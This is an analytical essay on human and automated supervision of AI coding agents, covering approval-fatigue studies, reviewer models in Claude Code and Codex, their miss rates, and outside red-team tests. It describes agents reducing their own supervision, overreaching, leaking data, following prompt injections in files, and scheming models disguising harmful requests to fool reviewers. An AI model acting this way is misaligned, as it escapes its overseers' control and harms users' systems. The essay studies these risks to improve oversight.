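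An agent can also reduce its own supervision indirectly, and Anthropic has the reviewer model block several ways of doing this by default. The agent may not send keystrokes to its own window to operate the controls as if it were the user. It may not write to the session record, which the reviewer model checks for approvals and limits. It also may not start a second agent that runs without human approval or isolation, because the second agent would do the work unsupervised while the first agent's settings stayed intact.

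These are mostly requirements for approval, so a person can still waive them. A user in manual approval can, by answering one prompt, let the agent edit its project's settings folder for the rest of the session. In bypass mode, such edits normally run without a prompt. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported an actual incident that involved removing an "obligation to be subservient".

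### What "allow this action?" leaves out

All of these rules rely on the person understanding what authority she is being asked to give the agent temporarily. An approval prompt typically shows an action, such as running a script that copies the next batch of records. The engineer may not see that the agent wrote the script after reading a stranger's note, or that the script will connect with an account that can also delete tables. If she approves, the script can use all of that account's permissions while it runs.

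Surapani and colleagues connect this to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its authority for someone who has no right to that particular operation. Checking that the agent holds a valid password does not prevent this, so they would have the system establish "whose authority is exercised, for what task", through which chain of delegation, on which target and within what limits. On this view, "allow this action?" is the wrong question, because a person can answer it correctly based on what she sees and still grant something she would have refused had she known these details.

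A prompt could also show the account, the server, whether the action can be undone and how long the permission lasts. Some of this is hard to work out from a command alone, though Anthropic's reviewer model already has instructions to consider what a command would do, including the contents of a script the agent has just written. A prompt could show a similar analysis to a person, but someone who has already answered 150 prompts would then have more to read at each one.

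If agents were not allowed to ask for wider permissions and people had to settle everything before the session started, users would probably loosen everything in advance. Anthropic found that many users under manual approval had set up blanket standing permissions for convenience, some covering any shell command, and it suspends the broadest of these while a session is in auto mode. Other users turned off all the prompts. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from people who faced too many requests, not from people whose agents could make none. But the incentive would be similar. At 10 p.m. the engineer cannot foresee every permission the migration will need, so she will grant extra ones if a missing permission could stall the job at 3 a.m.

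The reply seems right about requests, but it doesn't justify bundling. OpenAI recommends narrow standing permissions for routine work, such as one particular test command, and warns that a permission covering a whole programming language can remove the boundary it was meant to adjust. Following the same advice, the prompt could offer the engineer "further copying into the new tables, until 6 a.m." instead of a choice between one command and a new mode for the whole session. She would get most of the sleep she wants, and the deletion would still need separate approval.

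## How individual supervisors stop checking

After 150 approval prompts, a person may be answering them without reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment on how often people who answer such prompts notice a dangerous command. It also announced the switch from manual approval to automatic review for most users.

### One dangerous command per session

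Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's reviewer model blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also counted 800 commands that the model blocked but a tester approved, and 6 that the model allowed but a tester refused. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

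| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer model allowed | 6 | 110 |

A person kept behind the model as a second check would need to catch the 116 commands in the bottom row. The testers caught 6 of them, about 5%. Nearly all the commands they refused were ones the model also blocked. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the experiment gives little reason to think that a person answering an ordinary stream of prompts adds much to a working reviewer model.

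The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but the low initial rate is the bigger problem. Even early on, testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands, which tiredness from that session's prompts can't explain. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from earlier work. Others may not have understood the command or cared what happened to a test environment.

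### What the testers had to lose

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. That is a sensible design, since people who know they are looking for a dangerous command will probably find it. Knowing about the evaluation might still have made them more careful than usual, in which case the 13.6% figure makes them look more careful than they normally are.

On the other hand, they were not working on their own code. A tester who approves the deletion of a stranger's dummy files loses nothing, and reading every prompt slows down the coding work. The engineer handling her company's customer records has far more reason to read each prompt. The experiment can't separate these two opposing effects, so it doesn't show that she has a 5% chance of refusing a bad command at 2 a.m.

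The fall from 17% to 5% should depend less on the stakes, because testers had equally little to lose early and late. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it did not, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

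The scoring also ignores harmless commands that were blocked needlessly, so a tester or a model that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Those needless blocks matter a good deal to anyone trying to finish a job.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify a change of default, so an outside replication would be useful. Still, modest flaws in the study's design could not reverse a gap of 800 to 6. Willison, who has no stake in the product, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation does not make them behave safely, but he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

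### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's usage data show that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% the company reported in its earlier account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users are reading the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 deserves a refusal. A user who reads everything and judges it correctly will approve 99%, while a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the user approved the one bad command, which the planted prompt measured but the usage data don't record.

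Users reject 3% of individual actions but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. Some of this gap would remain even if users read both with the same care, because a plan for a whole job contains many more things to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

Standing permissions are better evidence that people want the prompts to stop. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with a shell permission was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

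Anthropic adds that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts someone who clicked once for a harmless command the same as someone who worked for a month without prompts. More worrying, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, though some of those presumably run on isolated machines where the agent can do little harm. People who have switched the prompts off no longer answer any, so the 97% rate describes only those who still answer them.

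*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of harm to users' files and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) In 80 of the 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Some cases fall into both groups. Because the analysis covers only reports of harm, it doesn't show how many sessions without prompts ended well.

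### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic gives a more favorable interpretation in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Experienced users choose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent nearly twice as often, which Anthropic sees as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

The rise in interruptions is only weak evidence that users still care what the agent does. Users who had stopped caring might interrupt less, but the switch away from manual approval could also explain the rise. Under manual approval, a user can correct the agent by saying no at the next prompt. Without those prompts, the user can correct it during the run only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if the user were paying less attention than before.

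In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step alone, or had changed the requirements. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. People seem to interrupt mainly to get the work done properly. That is useful, but the engineer needs to stop the agent if it is about to wipe a table.

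Anthropic mentions other explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so part of the change may only reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives less weight to the interruptions, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

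A second result in the same study makes the first harder to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as users granting more autonomy and getting better results, which may be true. But if more interruptions indicate active monitoring and fewer interventions indicate well-placed trust, counting them is a poor way to tell whether anyone is supervising.

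Supervisors do seem to have changed their method, but there is little evidence that the new method works. Planting a dangerous action in sessions without prompts would help settle this by showing how often people who say they are monitoring stop the agent in time.

### Reliable machines and repeated alarms

Psychologists were studying the same problem in aviation long before coding agents existed. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

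After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting its misses than people whose automation varied in reliability. In a further experiment, participants who only had to monitor the automation did so very well, whatever its reliability. The inattention therefore came from the combination of constant reliability and other work to do. A developer who answers prompts while writing code in another window is in a similar position. The engineer at 2 a.m. has less to distract her, but her session has lasted four hours, while each simulator session lasted half an hour.

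The better-known comparison is from medicine, where hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, wrong doses and drugs that interact badly, and doctors can override the warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and that doing so was often justified, for instance when the warning did not apply to the patient.

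An approval prompt gives a supervisor even less reason to stop than a drug alert gives a prescriber. Prescribing software raises an alert because it has detected a possible problem with a particular prescription, whereas under manual approval the harness shows a prompt for any command of a certain type. Supervisors should therefore be expected to approve prompts more often than prescribers override alerts, whether or not they are fatigued.

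### What people who supervise agents report

Recent surveys suggest that many developers know they don't read permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

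Of the same people, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they behave as they say, they are at least paying more attention to the requests that need it. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A product that learns from a user's answers could therefore mistake approvals she gave when tired for consent to the same actions in future.

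Developers who review code carefully seem to approve agent actions without close review about as often as other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced and 67% among everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review is a familiar professional duty, but a developer can check every line and still miss a command that copies a password, because the command leaves no trace in the code.

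Developers who knew about the risks of agents tended to check them less. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts, and the gap remained. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show that knowing about the risks makes developers careless, but it suggests that training them on those risks would be a weak remedy.

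Surveys depend on people judging their own attention, which they do badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the fault was silent, meaning the code still passed the visible checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence, since people spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they found the fault and under six where they did not. The study tested code review, not approval prompts, but there is little reason to expect people to judge their own attention better when they approve a command in two seconds.

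Records of real work show a milder drift than laboratory studies do. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects during 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

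Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring, as the explanation. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on, which weakens this evidence. The agents also received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Reviewers in the second half still withheld approval in almost two thirds of reviews, far above the 3% refusal rate for prompts.

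### Fewer prompts

The obvious remedy is to send reviewers fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this by comparing a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. It models a reviewer who tires, and finds that safety peaks when the reviewer sees only some of the actions. Beyond that peak, each extra prompt takes attention away from the others and lowers safety overall.

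Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the calculation. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands. If the engineer sees all of them late in a long session and refuses 5%, she stops five. If a filter shows her only 40 but keeps her as alert as the early testers, she refuses 17% of those and stops about seven. At those rates, she stops more with the filter as long as it shows her at least 30 of the 100. Fewer, more careful reviews can therefore be safer than many careless ones, but in both examples more than 90 dangerous commands go ahead unless something else blocks them.

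Someone also has to decide which prompts to drop. For the same work, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). If people disagree about which actions are risky, no filter can match everyone's judgment.

The best direct test of showing supervisors fewer prompts had discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out, including all seven that overreached. A third group first wrote rules for four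 kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| How permission worked | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approve what a model picks out | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Write rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people better at refusing. The group that wrote rules did worst, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, its members approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action by hand. People who had written "never" did not see those prompts, so those who did were probably more permissive to begin with. Writing rules may also have made people feel protected already. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the rest, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

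These results don't refute the fatigue theory, because 18 prompts in about ten minutes are too few to tire anyone. The participants did much better than Anthropic's professional testers. They read descriptions in ordinary language instead of shell commands, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had good reason to keep checking. They may also have wanted some of the actions they approved. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach only because the task had not mentioned it.

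Other evidence suggests that people can supervise a short task reasonably well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people watching an agent operate websites that contained manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervision made participants less likely to fall for the tricks, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also tended to follow the agent's path and notice less of the rest of the page.

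Asking less often also has a long-term drawback. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as one of the "ironies" of automation in industrial plants. Once machines do the routine work, the people in charge lose the familiarity they need when something goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the idea to people who see only an agent's rare anomalies, but notes that this is an argument by analogy and that nobody has measured the effect there. If the engineer had seen only the deletion of the old tables, she might have been fresher but less able to judge whether the copying before it had gone normally.

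Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people refused only one in seven dangerous commands. It makes sense only if the reviewer has a few consequential steps to check, has time to think, and has not already spent the night approving batches of copying.

### Reviewing the plan

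Approving a plan takes one decision, made while the supervisor is still fresh, whereas approving each step might take 150. Reviewing the plan also lets her object to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues found that current approval prompts give a person who rejects one command no clear way to rule out the idea behind it.

The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but no experiment has planted a dangerous step in a plan to see who notices. Even that test would be limited, because plan review is good for catching bad intentions but nearly useless for catching mistakes in execution. A plan for the migration would include deleting the old tables at the end, and the engineer could ask the agent to wait until morning. The plan would not show the wrong address in a single command, which emptied the developer's database in the July 2026 incident.

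Seeing the actual changes may help reduce slips. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) skipped close review less often when approving four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This may be only because careful people do both, but inspecting diffs was one of the few habits in the survey associated with more careful approval. A prompt could easily show something similar, such as the number of rows a command would delete.

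### Planting test prompts

Companies could use the method from Anthropic's experiment on their own staff, and several recent proposals would have them do so routinely. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest periodically inserting a materially wrong but harmless action among the real requests and intercepting it before it runs. The company would also track how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject requests. If the records show reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues would no longer describe the agent as one whose every important action a person approves, even if its settings require that approval.

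*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a way to use real cases, where the right answer is less obvious. Reviewers first judge past actions with ample time and information, and the company then compares those judgements with what people catch under a normal workload. The difference shows how much the workload reduces what they catch. The paper also proposes a maximum number of reviews per person, with planted errors helping to show when that limit is too high. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats a missed planted error as direct evidence of worse judgement and recommends a reviewer who does not benefit from approval. The engineer clearly fails that condition, because approving the agent's requests gets her to bed sooner.

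AI companies have so far tested their reviewer models more than the staff who examine what those models flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, has planted failures to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewer models miss. The paper found no published test of this kind for the staff. Anthropic's 1,053 testers stood in for ordinary users, so they do not fill that gap.

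The method clearly works as a measurement, but it is much less certain that it also keeps people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. When the next task contained a silent fault, participants found it 50% of the time (12 of 24). When one sound task came in between, they found it in 1 of 11 attempts. The second figure rests on only six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, the effect of seeing a failure wears off almost at once, and a monthly test prompt would measure how well a company's reviewers check the agent's work without making them better at it.

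Telling people what they missed may have a longer effect. Halfway through the same study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent faults before seeing the results and 51% afterwards, though their confidence hardly changed. Because everyone got this feedback, practice with the tasks could account for some or all of the improvement.

Frequent test prompts would add to the load they measure, and reviewers might learn to recognise them, but a few well-placed ones still seem worthwhile. In the migration, the harness could show the engineer one planted deletion at 1 a.m. and block it whatever she answered. If she approved it, she would learn at once that she had stopped reading, while the old tables still existed and their deletion could wait until morning.

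## Handing approvals to a second AI model

Claude Code and Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer model instead of to the engineer. Fatigue does not affect the model's reviews, but people no longer see most of the requests.

### The route a command takes in auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks whether a tool call needs review. It applies the user's rules, such as prohibitions and narrow standing permissions. Read-only actions, such as searching the project's files, then normally run without review, and so do most edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including most shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents. Since 23 September 2026, read-only shell commands must also wait for a verdict when the review runs on Anthropic's servers.

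Because of the exemption for edits, auto mode removes some checks entirely and hands others to the reviewer model. Under manual approval, the engineer would get a prompt before the agent changed a script in her project. In auto mode, neither she nor the reviewer model checks the change first. Anthropic reasons that she can inspect it later through version control, which records changes to a project's files. The unreviewed edit also matters less because, if the agent then runs the script, the reviewer model has instructions to judge what the script would do.

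In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad standing permissions because they take effect before the reviewer model checks an action. A permission covering every Python command, for example, would let the agent do almost anything without review. A permission for a single test command stays in force. Anthropic based its list of dangerous permissions on those it had seen users write, and it acknowledges that no such list will be complete.

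### Two stages

The reviewer model checks each command in up to two stages. In the first, it can only answer yes or no and is instructed to block the command if in doubt. A command that passes runs immediately. If the model blocks the command, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the command runs. Most commands don't need this slower second stage.

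In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the reviewer, which then ran on its model Sonnet 4.6. The harmless actions in the test came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The 52 overreaching actions were also real, but the 1,000 attempts to leak data were synthetic.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
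| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage cuts the needless blocks from about 850 to 40. It also releases about five of the 52 overreaching actions that the first stage had caught, and it can't catch anything new because it receives only what the first stage blocked. Anthropic chose to let a larger number of dangerous actions through so that it could interrupt users far less often. That choice is defensible for a product whose users might otherwise turn off review.

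These rates may not describe the current reviewer. By November, Claude Code used Sonnet 5 by default for reviews that it requests itself, and users could choose another model. If a review on Anthropic's servers returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code usually falls back on its own reviewer.

### Why the agent's explanations are missing

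The reviewer model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent nor a stranger's text in a file can persuade it to approve a harmful action. Suppose a file tells the agent to send a project's passwords to a web address. The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it sees that the agent is trying to send the passwords and that the user never asked it to.

When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at spotting overreach, perhaps because the agent's account of events biased its judgement. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

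With the chosen combination, the reviewer can't tell, for example, whether an agent that deletes a job called "abc123" found that name in a list or invented it.

The agent still reads the hostile file, so a separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning when it finds what look like planted instructions.

### Codex reviews only the exits

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a narrower job. It judges only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the agent's sandbox stays the same.

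*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI gave the job of approving actions to a separate model. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

In an example of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, the agent carries out 9,280 in the sandbox and asks to leave it for the other 720. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user. With Auto-review, a second model approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stops and asks the user. The user answers 3 requests instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction that is consistent with OpenAI's April 2026 estimate of roughly 200-fold.

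Some of those 713 approvals could be mistakes. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had already approved themselves. A model that approved everything would have scored 100% on this measure, and some users may have approved requests by reflex.

The safety tests are more informative, though they use synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent overreached. If 10 of the 720 requests had been like these, it would have let about one through. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate was 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering, although OpenAI thinks most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

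Whether Auto-review checks a command in the migration depends on what the sandbox already permits. If the sandbox blocks the live database, every command that needs the database goes to review. If the engineer opened that connection earlier to avoid some prompts, the agent could delete the old tables without making a request, so Auto-review would not check the command.

### Attacks by outside testers

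Anthropic also had an outside organization, Apollo Research, try to defeat its reviewer in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic then hardened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

Apollo retested the reviewer with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Anthropic had studied, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If it had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would have missed just under 8% of them in the retest, so the improvement probably extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

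Anthropic warns that the 7% figure does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Misses in ordinary use are not necessarily rarer, however. In March, the reviewer missed 17% of the real overreaching actions and 5.7% of the synthetic leaks, perhaps because an agent that goes too far while trying to help looks much like one doing its job. Anthropic gave no new figure for the real cases when it published the Apollo results in August.

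Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic in July, running 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. This is weak evidence that Anthropic has the better reviewer. Only 0.09% of the attacks had worked on Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. In Full Access mode, which has neither a sandbox nor a reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's safeguards therefore cut the success rate by more than two thirds. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

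### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session for harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

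Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its system flagged each mode. The ranking would reverse if the system flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, if it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions.

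Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. In March, Anthropic had told them not to treat it as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for work on live databases, where serious harm is easiest to do. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may have contained more actions, and so more chances for something to go wrong, which would make auto mode's lower figure more impressive.

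Serious harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions, which suggests that having a person at the prompt did not reliably prevent it. These results do not establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

### How auto mode became the default

For the first few months, users had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. In early June, Anthropic (2026) extended it to people who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, who also had to opt in.

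On 7 August Anthropic announced that, from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode for users who had not chosen a mode. Users who had chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch, and defaults set by administrators stayed in force. Enterprise and API customers kept the old default so that administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them "in the coming month" and promised to notify Enterprise administrators first.

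Since 28 September, according to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan and provider unless someone has configured another mode. Anthropic's November documentation confirms this, with an exception for organisations under the HIPAA configuration. An Enterprise company that keeps Claude Code up to date and has set no default therefore gets auto mode.

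It is unclear whether Enterprise administrators got the promised notice. The changelog is public, but its line about the new default is one of dozens. Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry on the change up to 12 November, but they also omit the August switch, so the missing entry is poor evidence about what Anthropic sent to administrators privately. Users get a notice when the new default first starts one of their sessions in auto mode, but that doesn't give administrators time to review the change.

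On 22 October, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations. Claude Code had already switched, so the promise presumably concerns Anthropic's other apps. Most of those were due to switch on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic had also turned auto mode on by default in Claude Science, another product that runs code.

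On 29 September, Anthropic extended the new default to some runs that a program starts with nobody at the screen, namely those that go through outside cloud providers or have usage reporting turned off. It reversed this change on 16 October. During those 17 days, a reviewer model could approve actions in these runs that the harness would otherwise have refused, possibly with nobody watching.

A vendor can therefore reduce supervision at thousands of companies without anyone there making a decision. Hightower, who writes a newsletter about agent harnesses, warned in August that if a company's written control says the developer approves each action, "that control expires today". The written control would still be in the policy, and an auditor might still accept it. A company can protect itself by setting its own default, even if it matches the vendor's current one.

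Anthropic published more evidence for this change than most software companies do for a new default, but it also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, though the most productive developers may have adopted it first.

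### What people no longer decide

Whether auto mode is safer depends on what it replaces. In March, Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who run agents without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every request carefully. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people still read that carefully by their 150th prompt. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had given standing permission to every command beginning with "python". For these users, a reviewer model that sets such permissions aside adds a missing check.

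Auto mode also stops some serious errors. In one session at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another session, it blocked commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

But a person often isn't consulted when the reviewer blocks an action. In OpenAI's illustration, the agent found another way after four of the seven denials without asking the user. Claude Code shows the user a list of blocked actions while the agent looks for a safer route, and it goes back to asking the user for approval only after repeated blocks. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. He shelved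 it when auto mode arrived. Zhou's design has an advantage for the engineer's migration, because she would want to know that the agent had tried to delete a table even if the reviewer stopped it.

Some experienced users return to manual checks when a mistake would be serious. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. These exceptions are more credible because Anthropic published the accounts to promote auto mode. They also show a weakness in making auto mode the default, since, unlike the Gusto engineer, someone who has never thought about permission modes will leave it on for dangerous work.

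Neither company presents its reviewer as a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which researchers call scheming. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands even when the model was not scheming. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice, and it tuned auto mode to catch excessive helpfulness and honest mistakes. A reviewer would still stop a hidden plan if one of its steps broke a rule, but could miss a plan whose steps all looked ordinary.

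Going back to manual approval would not solve this problem, because a request that looks harmless to the reviewer model would probably look harmless to the engineer too. Neither reviewer model reads the agent's private reasoning, and both companies describe monitoring that reasoning as a complement to reviewing the agent's actions.

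## Automatic rules that relax or restore supervision

At 2 a.m. the engineer has to judge whether the agent has earned less supervision. An automatic rule could replace her judgment, for example by dropping the prompts for copying after 100 approvals in a row. Under such rules, an agent starts under close supervision and gets more freedom as its record improves. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages. At first the agent only gives advice. Later it plans and acts jointly with people, then carries out limited tasks under human review, and finally works more independently within policy limits. Under this framework, the agent should move up because of "demonstrated reliability", not because someone assumes it is ready.

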